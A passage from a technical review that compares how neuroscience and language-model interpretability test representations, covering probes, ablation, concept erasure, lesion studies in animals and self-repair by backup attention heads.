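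Xun's small push could therefore have missed a real effect, at least in the later checkpoints. By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers separated the labels with an AUROC of 0.968, so information about the variable was reaching the output by some route, even though Xun's push had no measurable effect. This is another reason to doubt that the models ignore the variable. The study shows that a modest push along the direction of an almost perfect probe may change nothing. It cannot show whether the direction or the size of the push explains the null result, but Ravulapalli and Chadha's results make size the better guess for the late checkpoints.

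Too small a push is a less likely explanation for Walsh and Barkett's results. They pushed Gemma toward "settled" at strengths of 50 to 150, and toward "still on paper" at 50, enough to disturb the format of some answers. They also used the difference between average activations as the direction, which avoids the problem with probe weights in the two-unit example. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength, and the average rose slightly whichever way they pushed. In a rougher test that asked the model to classify the situation, its rate of answering "realized" changed as expected, rising from 14% to 20% with the push toward "settled" and falling to 12% with the push toward "still on paper". The direction may somewhat influence how the model describes the situation without reliably influencing how much it bets.

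### What probes are still good for

Probes can help researchers decide where to intervene. In the time it would take to run a few careful interventions, researchers can probe saved activations at every layer and token position, then concentrate on the places where the variable is readable. The results are more useful for choosing where to intervene than for choosing a direction to push the activations, since the probe's own direction may be a poor one. A failed probe is weak grounds for ruling out a place, because the variable may be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

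A probe can be useful for monitoring even if it reads a signal that doesn't affect behaviour, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. When Bhardwaj and colleagues added progress along their probe's direction at the robot model's first layer, the arm's actions did not move toward those of a later stage, and probes at later layers detected no change. They could still use the same signal to detect failures, by flagging a run when the probe's progress reading fell too far below what was expected by that time. This detected unfamiliar conditions about as well as methods trained on labelled examples of failure.

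Such an alarm works only as long as the correlation behind it holds. A probe that reads progress from images alone, as their first one apparently did, would miss a robot that is smoothly carrying out the wrong instruction. Further training can also break the correlation. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through additional training on programming tasks, and the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86% to 71%. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%, so about half the loss came from the old probe no longer matching the model. Anyone who uses a probe as a monitor has to retest it against behaviour after each update.

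## Removing a representation: lesions, ablation and erasure

A probe can find information that a system never uses. A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the behaviour fails. Neuroscientists call the destruction of brain tissue a lesion and its temporary silencing an inactivation. In interpretability research, ablation removes a component of a network, and concept erasure edits activations so that a certain kind of probe can no longer read a variable. In both fields, conclusions about the same system can depend on what the experimenter removes, what they put in its place and what they compare the result with.

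### Silencing part of a brain

The main methods used in animals differ in how long their effects last and how precisely they hit their target. The table draws on two reviews, Bell and Bultitude's *Methods matter* (2018) and Slonina, Poole and Bizley's *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (2022).

| Method | How it works | Timing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical removal | A surgeon cuts or sucks out tissue | Permanent | Can cover large areas, but also destroys nerve fibres that merely pass through |
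| Toxin | An injection overstimulates neurons until they die | Permanent | Can spare passing fibres, but its spread is hard to check |
| Drug such as muscimol | Strengthens inhibition, so that neurons fire less | Full effect after 10–20 minutes, lasting hours | Small area, depending on how far the drug diffuses |
| Cooling | A cold loop on the brain's surface reduces spiking | Minutes to begin, up to an hour to wear off | Large area near the surface; blood vessels can carry the cold elsewhere |
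| Optogenetics | Light acts on proteins that the experimenter has made chosen neurons produce | Milliseconds to hours | Can target one type of cell, but may miss many of the cells |

An experimenter who silences a whole brain area will probably silence parts of its neighbours too, but sparing the neighbours may leave enough of the target working to support the behaviour. Slonina and colleagues describe an example from research on the auditory cortex. Experimenters had attributed large deficits in locating sounds to the loss of the primary auditory cortex. A later study inactivated that area and a neighbour, the dorsal zone, and found deficits that large only when both areas were silenced. The earlier work had probably credited the primary area with some of the dorsal zone's contribution.

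Optogenetics is the fastest method, but its effects can be hard to predict because neurons excite and inhibit one another. In one experiment, suppressing a class of inhibitory neurons in one layer of the cortex increased the activity of the same class in downstream layers. The light also warms the tissue, so experimenters need a control for heat.

Permanent and temporary removal can have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude cite work on the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at suppressing eye movements, but temporary disruption with magnetic pulses made people better at it. After permanent damage, the brain has time to reorganise, and the two methods disturb the tissue in different ways.

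Whether a lesion produces a deficit can depend on the task. Slonina and colleagues give the example of animals trained to tell a rising tone from a falling one. Animals without auditory cortex do very badly if both tones sweep through the same frequencies. If the frequencies only partly overlap, the deficit is mild, because the first or last frequency is enough to identify the tone. An experimenter who used only the easier version would underestimate what the auditory cortex does.

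### What takes the place of a missing activation

In an artificial network, the experimenter can remove exactly one neuron, one attention head or one set of weights. But later layers still need a number in that place, so the experimenter has to supply one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs.
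- Resample ablation uses its value on another input, often one that calls for a different answer.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant harms the model's performance least.

Suppose a network outputs "plural" when y = a − c is positive and "singular" when y is negative. Plural and singular subjects are equally common. Unit a is 6 for plural subjects and 4 for singular ones, and unit c is always 5.

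| Unit replaced | With zero | With its average | With its value from the opposite input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | y = −5, always "singular" | y = 0, no answer either way | every answer flips |
| c | y = 6 or 4, always "plural" | no change | no change |

Zeroing either unit cuts accuracy to 50%, although only a carries information about number. Unit c carries none because it never varies, like the gate in the earlier toy network. The other two replacements leave c's contribution intact, so they show which unit carries the information.

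*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference in general terms by splitting a component's output into its average and its departure from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the departure. Resample ablation also supplies wrong information. In the example, setting unit a to its average leaves the network without an answer, while setting it to its value from the opposite input makes the network answer wrongly every time. One weakness of mean ablation is that the average may be a value the unit never takes, such as 5 for unit a.

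Replacing a component's output with zeros or with its average sometimes gives similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. The two methods can also disagree. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, the practical forms of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper therefore used zeros in its main analysis, and it treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

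### Removing one direction

A variable may lie along a direction that involves many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Instead of deleting the neurons, an experimenter can remove the part of the activation that lies along that direction. For an activation h and a direction w of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

If h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The part of h along w is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along w, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Any other activation that differs from h only along w also becomes (0.8, −0.6), so downstream computation receives the same input in each case.

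This is zero ablation of a direction. Mean ablation instead sets the component along w to its average. If the average is 1.5, the result is (0.8, −0.6) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 0.6).

Removing the direction that a probe reads may not remove the variable. In the earlier two-unit example, p = v + n, q = n and the output is p + q, where v is the variable of interest (+1 or −1) and n is an unrelated signal that averages zero. When n is 3, the activation is (4, 3) for v = +1 and (2, 3) for v = −1. A perfect probe computes p − q, and removing its direction turns the two activations into (3.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 2.5). These still differ, and the outputs are still 7 and 5. An experimenter who relied on this test alone would wrongly conclude that v had no effect on the output.

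Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by training a linear probe, removing the directions the probe uses, and repeating both steps on what is left until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round removes the direction along which p and q rise together. Both activations become (0, 0), so n is removed along with v.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does less damage and needs no repetition. It relies on a fact about linear probes: if the average activation is the same for every label, ordinary training gives a probe nothing better than a constant guess. LEACE computes the linear edit that equalises these averages while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. With two labels, the formula is

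h′ = h − [u · (h − m) / (u · d)] d, where u = Σ⁻¹d

Here m is the overall average activation, d is the difference between the averages for the two labels, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Multiplying u by a constant doesn't change the edit. In the example, m = (0, 0), d = (2, 0) and u points along (1, −1). For h = (4, 3), the fraction is 1/2, so LEACE subtracts (1, 0) and leaves (3, 3). For h = (2, 3), the fraction is −1/2, and the result is again (3, 3). The output is now 6 in both cases. The edit has removed the effect of v and kept that of n. A nonlinear probe might still recover a variable after either kind of erasure.

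### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT, an early language model from Google, uses the grammatical information that probes can read in it. They erased one property at a time from the model's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, the model could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time without erasure.

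| Property erased | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
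| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The two rows for part of speech give good evidence of use, because erasing that information did much more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but the evidence there is weaker. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions does about 94% of the damage. When they repeated the experiment with the target word hidden from the model, erasure and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.7%, which by their own rule is no evidence of use.

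As a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the erasure had removed more than the intended property. They gave the model the erased labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had also removed other information when erasing grammatical relations.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that probes can read but the model may not use. Probes identified them far more accurately than always guessing the most common label would, yet erasing them did not make the model worse at predicting words. This result applies only to the final layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

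They also report that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value. That figure uses raw accuracies, so the probe for types of name ranks first at 93.5%, even though always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%. The correlation is 0.77 if we subtract each property's guessing baseline from its probe accuracy and rank importance by the loss in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. The phrase-boundary result doesn't depend on them, and it is enough to refute the general claim that a property is used if it can be decoded.

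### Why a deficit has to be specific

A drug can make a monkey fail a memory test without acting on its memory, by making it too drowsy to press a lever. Experimenters therefore look for a dissociation, which Bell and Bultitude define as a lesion that impairs one function and leaves another intact. Suppose damage to area A lowers a patient's grammar score from 90 to 60 but their arithmetic score only from 90 to 88. General drowsiness would probably have lowered the arithmetic score more.

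The grammar test might still be more sensitive to any kind of damage. A double dissociation rules this out. If damage to area B lowers arithmetic to 60 and leaves grammar at 88, neither test can be more sensitive to damage in general. In the classic example, damage to Broca's area tends to leave people with halting, ungrammatical speech that makes sense, while damage to Wernicke's area tends to leave them with fluent speech that doesn't.

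Even a double dissociation does not show what the damaged part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers fully understand. In a simulation, they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
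|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two binary digits, and each game needs a slightly different set of them. Removing one transistor could therefore stop only *Donkey Kong*, and removing another only *Space Invaders*. This would be a textbook double dissociation, even though neither transistor is specialised for its game. Naming each transistor after the game that fails without it would give a wrong account of how the chip works. Jonas and Kording add that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, instead of running a whole game.

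The counts also depend on the details of the test. Jonas and Kording describe removing transistors, but they forced each one to stay on. Forcing transistors off might have identified a different set, just as setting neurons' activity to zero can identify different neurons than setting it to its average. A game counted as working if the chip drew its first frame, so the experiment could not detect transistors that matter only later in play.

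Searching for a lesion with a particular effect makes it even harder to infer what the removed part normally does. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to guide a search for attention heads whose removal would make a language model's output resemble that of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Removing heads produced the intended pattern in 38 of 42 settings. This shows that such lesions exist, but because the search selected them by their effect on the output, it is much weaker evidence that the heads normally do what the patients' damaged brain areas did before the damage.

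### Language units in language models

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same comparison to language models. They ran 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words through each model, then ranked its units (the individual numbers in every layer's output) by how reliably they were higher for sentences. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units.

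They then ablated the highest-ranked units in ten models and compared the result with ablating the same number of random units. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so after losing a random 1% of its units, but after losing the top 1% of language units it produced strings of "fool". Removing only 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The drop was 0.8 standard deviations for language units and 0.1 for random ones.

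The random units show that the damage didn't come merely from the number of units removed, but they are still an imperfect control, according to Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Language models contain a few outlier neurons with activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even recording these values imprecisely ruins a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method that selects neurons by differences in activation will tend to pick these outliers, and that zeroing them would ruin the model's performance whether or not they are involved in language.

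This objection doesn't account for how AlKhamissi and colleagues chose their units. They ranked units by a t-value, which divides the difference between a unit's responses to sentences and to made-up words by a measure of how much its responses vary. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both quantities by 20 and leaves the t-value unchanged, so large activations alone would not put a unit at the top. But some outliers may also respond reliably to sentences, and zeroing those would still do disproportionate damage. A better control would use random units with the same typical activation size as the language units.

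The number of random draws matters as well. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) found that the results of zeroing varied considerably depending on which units it hit, with a standard deviation equal to 23.6% of the mean, compared with 5.3% for adding noise. AlKhamissi and colleagues used three random sets per model, which gives only a rough idea of the effects of random damage.

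The researchers acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that a model without its language units cannot understand its instructions, so it fails every task presented in words. The experiment shows that these units matter more than random ones, but it doesn't separate language from reasoning. Using similar comparisons, the researchers found units specialised for reasoning or for understanding other people's beliefs in only some of the models.

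### How the choice of ablation changes the conclusion

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did find a separation between language and reasoning. They tested six models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task had pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They ranked each task's neurons by the difference in activation between the two questions multiplied by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the answer.

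They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a different task, replaced their activations with those from the paired question with the other answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 when they didn't. Language neurons were the most specific. Replacing them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 on the rest. The difference for social reasoning was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

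Han and colleagues repeated the test in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two other replacements. Each cell gives the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the loss on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons ablated | Value from the paired question | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
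| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods support the conclusion that the domains rely on partly separate neurons, but they give different estimates of how much each domain depends on its own. Replacing the physical-reasoning neurons lowers the score by 14.9 points with one method and 1.8 with another. Formal reasoning appears to depend most on its neurons under the first two methods, while language appears to under the third.

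Han and colleagues point out that the paired values do the most damage partly because they push the model toward the wrong answer. The way they chose the neurons probably contributes too. They ranked neurons by the estimated effect of that same replacement, which favours neurons for which it does the most harm. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found a similar dependence on the replacement values when it compared methods of ranking a model's components. Some gradient-based methods did well when the test swapped in values from another input, but much less well when it used zeros.

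Zero ablation probably doesn't explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues failed to separate language from reasoning, since zeroing the language neurons in Qwen lowered scores on tasks in other domains by only 0.7 points (see table). A more likely reason is that the two groups removed different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units that respond to sentences in general, and took them from the output of whole layers, which carries all kinds of information. Han and colleagues chose neurons inside the layers, selecting those that help decide between two particular answers. They also removed a smaller share and used larger models, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause.

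The method for choosing which units to remove can reverse a finding. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 of the 17, removing the English neurons did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. The asymmetry reversed under a different measure of which neurons matter, so the first result does not establish that models have a specialised system for Chinese and none for English.

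### Removing everything else

An ablation can ruin a behaviour without touching all the parts that produce it, so a successful test may still leave much of the mechanism undiscovered. Hanna and colleagues therefore reverse the procedure. They keep a small set of connections, called a circuit, and replace the signals on all the others with those from an input that calls for a different answer. They measure how much of the behaviour survives by the circuit's faithfulness:

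F = (score with the circuit − score on the other input) / (normal score − score on the other input)

For subject–verb agreement, the score is the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones. Suppose the model normally scores 0.8, the other input gives −0.6, and the circuit alone gives 0.6. Then F = 1.2 / 1.4 = 0.86, so the circuit preserves 86% of the difference.

Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. For subject–verb agreement, these contained an average of 0.71% of a model's connections. A circuit can pass this test and still omit connections that the full model uses. If some of the omitted connections work against the correct answer, removing them improves the score and can raise faithfulness above 1.

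## Why behaviour can survive a removal or recover from it

When an experimenter silences a brain area and the animal performs as well as before, the area may play no part in the behaviour, the silencing may have missed too many of the relevant neurons, or other areas may have made up for the loss. A deficit is ambiguous too, because silencing one area can disturb others.

### The dispute over area LIP

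Monkeys in decision experiments often report what they saw by looking at one of two targets. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, fire faster as evidence builds up for the target they respond to. This made LIP a leading candidate for the place where the brain adds up evidence.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on two monkeys that judged the direction of a moving pattern. They injected muscimol into LIP in some sessions and into the motion area MT in others.

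| Area | Average choice probability | Sessions with the area silenced | Loss of sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7%, indistinguishable from zero |

Activity in LIP predicted the monkeys' choices far better than activity in MT did, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on their judgements. Nearby electrodes showed that the drug had silenced the neurons. The drug also changed the monkeys' choices in a simpler task, in which they could look at either of two remembered targets. LIP in each hemisphere mainly serves the opposite side of the visual field, and the monkeys chose targets on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9% less often.

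Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision signals in LIP do not appear critical for computing the decision. They looked for signs of compensation, such as a deficit that faded within a session or from one session to the next, and found none. In six more sessions, they put both targets on the affected side to limit how much LIP in the other hemisphere could help, and again saw no clear deficit. They acknowledged that other areas might compensate too quickly for their method to detect.

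*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) did find a deficit. The researchers first mapped the part of LIP whose neurons keep firing while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on the affected side, and 80–100% of the time when it was on the other side.

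The bias then faded and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. The neurons stayed silent throughout. At the end of a session, two of the monkeys still preferred fruit on the unaffected side, so they had compensated only in the task they were practising.

Averaging can hide a deficit that fades. If a bias of 20 percentage points shrinks steadily to zero over 500 trials, its average over 1,000 trials is only 5 points. But Katz and colleagues had looked for fading, so averaging alone probably doesn't explain why they found no deficit. A better explanation is that they silenced too little tissue. When Jeurissen and colleagues injected 8 microlitres in one session instead of their usual 20, they saw no effect on behaviour either. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the striking motion stimulus in the earlier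 study gave the monkeys little reason to add up evidence over time. This is less convincing, because Katz and colleagues also found no deficit with the traditional moving dots.

Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". Their result shows that LIP can influence these decisions, but not that it adds up the evidence. A monkey that neglected one side would show the same bias, and the effect on sensitivity was inconsistent across animals. They reply that LIP in the other hemisphere also represents the evidence for both choices, so silencing one side would mainly produce a bias even if LIP does add up evidence. This is plausible, but if it is right, silencing one side cannot distinguish neglect from a loss of evidence accumulation.

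### A deficit without a loss of information

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) described the opposite error in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They found that briefly silencing a brain area in rats or songbirds could have very different effects from permanently destroying it, as The Scientist reported in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*. Briefly silencing NIf, a region in the zebra finch forebrain, disrupted the bird's learned song, but birds that had permanently lost the region recovered their song within days.

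The song was disrupted because suddenly losing input from NIf upset the activity of HVC, a song-control region. After a permanent lesion, HVC had time to readjust, and the song came back. Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguished instructive areas, which supply information that the behaviour depends on, from permissive areas, which only keep other parts working normally, for example by sending them steady excitation.

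Suppose a downstream area fires at a rate of s + t − 5, or not at all if that number is negative. The signal s is 1 for one note of the song and 3 for another, and t is a steady input of 5 from a permissive area. The downstream area then fires at 1 for the first note and 3 for the second. Without t, it is silent for both notes and the song fails. If the downstream area later becomes more excitable, so that the 5 subtracted in the formula drops to 0, the rates return to 1 and 3. The sudden loss of the permissive area stopped the song even though that area carried no information about the notes.

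A later experiment, reported in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, used light to interfere with NIf's connections to HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time while four birds sang. The song didn't measurably change. It should have changed during the interference if NIf supplied its pattern from moment to moment, but a short gap in a steady input might do no harm. The interference may also have been too weak to affect the song, although the same light did change HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds.

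### Silencing briefly, then continuously, then briefly again

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, designed a test to tell the two roles apart. They applied it to the visual area V1 in mice that licked a spout when they detected a striped patch on a screen, and measured how much contrast the mice needed to detect the patch.

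The results of surgery alone had been ambiguous. Seven mice needed much more contrast the day after losing V1, but largely recovered within ten days. Either V1 had been permissive and a later area had readjusted, or V1 had been instructive and the mice had found another source of information. The surgery had also caused neuron loss in the part of the thalamus that sends visual signals to V1, so even the lasting deficit might not have been due to the loss of V1 itself.

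In 13 other mice, the researchers used a light-sensitive protein to silence V1 reversibly. For six days they silenced it for a few seconds at a time, on a third of the trials. For the next six days they silenced it throughout each session, which lasted about an hour, and let it work normally between sessions. They then went back to silencing it on a third of the trials. The main hypotheses predict different results:

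| Hypothesis | Brief silencing | Continuous silencing | Brief silencing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and a later area readjusts for good | deficit | recovery | no deficit |
| V1 is instructive, but the mice switch to another source for good | deficit | recovery | no deficit |
| V1 is instructive, and the mice use another source only while V1 is unavailable | deficit | recovery | deficit returns |
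| Nothing can make up for the loss of V1 | deficit | deficit persists | deficit |

Brief silencing of V1 severely impaired detection at first, but the mice recovered under continuous silencing. Quintana and colleagues date the recovery to the first full day, although their text and a figure caption give conflicting statistical tests for that day. By the sixth day, the mice detected the patch about as well as they did on trials without light. When brief silencing resumed, the deficit returned within one session. They conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task, and that mice can use another source when V1 is unavailable for long enough.

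The test gives stronger evidence for an instructive role than for a permissive one. Quintana and colleagues say that if the deficit had not returned, this would have suggested that V1 was permissive. But they also recognise that a mouse would have shown no deficit if it had permanently switched to another source.

Even this result has another possible explanation. A later area might have readjusted during each continuous session and gone back to normal overnight, when V1 was working. The mice should then have started each session badly, but they did as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. This does not rule out a readjustment that takes only minutes, which could help when the light is on all session but not when it comes on a few seconds before the patch. However, that readjustment would have had to become faster with practice, because the mice had not recovered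 during their first half-session of continuous silencing.

The silencing was also incomplete. In recordings from three mice, continuous light reduced V1's firing by about 76%, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity. The recovery after surgery shows that they can also use sources outside V1.

### Backup heads in a language model

Language models can compensate for a removal too, even though nothing in them changes between runs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues discovered this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). They gave it sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, then name John again as the one giving something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They scored the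 model by the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The average score was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to make later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative heads instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

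Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The score fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, were now making the correct name more likely. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found the same pattern with their own prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

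Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups were a product of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But *The Hydra Effect* reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In that model, removing one attention layer made the attention layer two layers later contribute more to the answer.

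Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared the amount a head adds directly to the correct token's logit, called its direct effect, with the change in that logit when they removed the head. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually partial, but it varied widely from token to token, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

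### How a network compensates without learning

Each later component of a network computes a fixed function of the earlier components' outputs, so removing a head changes what the later components output. The weights stay the same, so the network compensates as much as it ever will on its first run after the removal, whereas the monkeys without LIP needed hundreds of trials to compensate.

Some self-repair happens because another component was partly cancelling the effect of the removed one. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the correct name's logit, and a negative head subtracts 40% of whatever they add, leaving 1.8. Removing the name movers also ends the negative head's subtraction of 1.2, so the logit falls by 1.8 instead of 3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to the two negative heads.

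In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this kind of opposition in five of seven model families, where each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nobody has removed anything. The pattern develops during training. It is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backups in that model.

Normalisation also causes self-repair. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its activations by a measure of their size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so dividing by the new size magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, including 0.5 from the head, and the removal magnifies the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect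 on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

Backup heads may also respond to a signal that a task is unfinished. When Rushing and Nanda gave GPT-2's backup heads the activations that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. This suggests that the name movers, or other components between them and the backups, normally write something that suppresses this copying.

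Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked whether such components switch on after a removal or respond in proportion all along. They used four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict, and changed their signal in steps. They then measured how much other components contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted

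E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal values, 0 when their signal is gone, and −1 when they have the values from the opposite statement. "Own" is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the main neurons. With own = 0 and γ = −0.4, the contribution goes from −0.4 to 0 when the signal disappears. The component has only stopped opposing the main neurons, though it looks as if it is compensating for their loss. A backup that switched on would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

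The straight line fitted well. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably to the main neurons, and 52 of those opposed them. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a response that is already present before any removal. Gong and colleagues' results partly fit this conclusion. GPT-2's backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the removal, and their response grew as more name movers were removed.

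But the evidence does not establish a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task, and chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth. In GPT-2, three of the ten heads they could test did not follow the line. They also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, so its importance probably varies between tasks.

### Deleting a unit and reversing it

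In the earlier toy network with a backup, the output reads a unless a is zero, in which case it reads b. Suppose a third unit, c, copies the input x just as a and b do, but nothing reads it. The table shows what happens when x is +1.

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| None | +1 |
| Set a to zero | +1 |
| Reverse a | −1 |
| Set b to zero | +1 |
| Set c to zero | +1 |
| Set a and b to zero | 0 |
| Set a and c to zero | +1 |

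Deleting a sets it to zero, and b then determines the output, so the output doesn't change. Reversing a flips the output because b has no effect unless a is zero.

Changing one unit at a time in the intact network can't distinguish the backup b from the useless unit c, because both copy the input and neither affects the output. The difference appears only once a is removed. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

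In real models, reversing a signal doesn't always flip the output. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the value of the main neuron in a Llama model with its value from the opposite statement, the margin in favour of the correct verdicts fell from 7.78 to 3.67 but did not change sign. Other parts of the model still supported the correct verdict.

### What to do after a null result

The first check is whether the removal worked. In an animal, this means recording from the silenced tissue and estimating how much of the relevant area the drug or light reached. A task that the removal should affect also helps, such as the free choice between targets that Katz and colleagues included. In a network, a probe can show whether the variable is still readable after the edit.

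The next step is to look at the results before averaging them. Early trials and first sessions may show a deficit that later disappears. In a language model, large effects on individual prompts may cancel out, leaving a small average effect.

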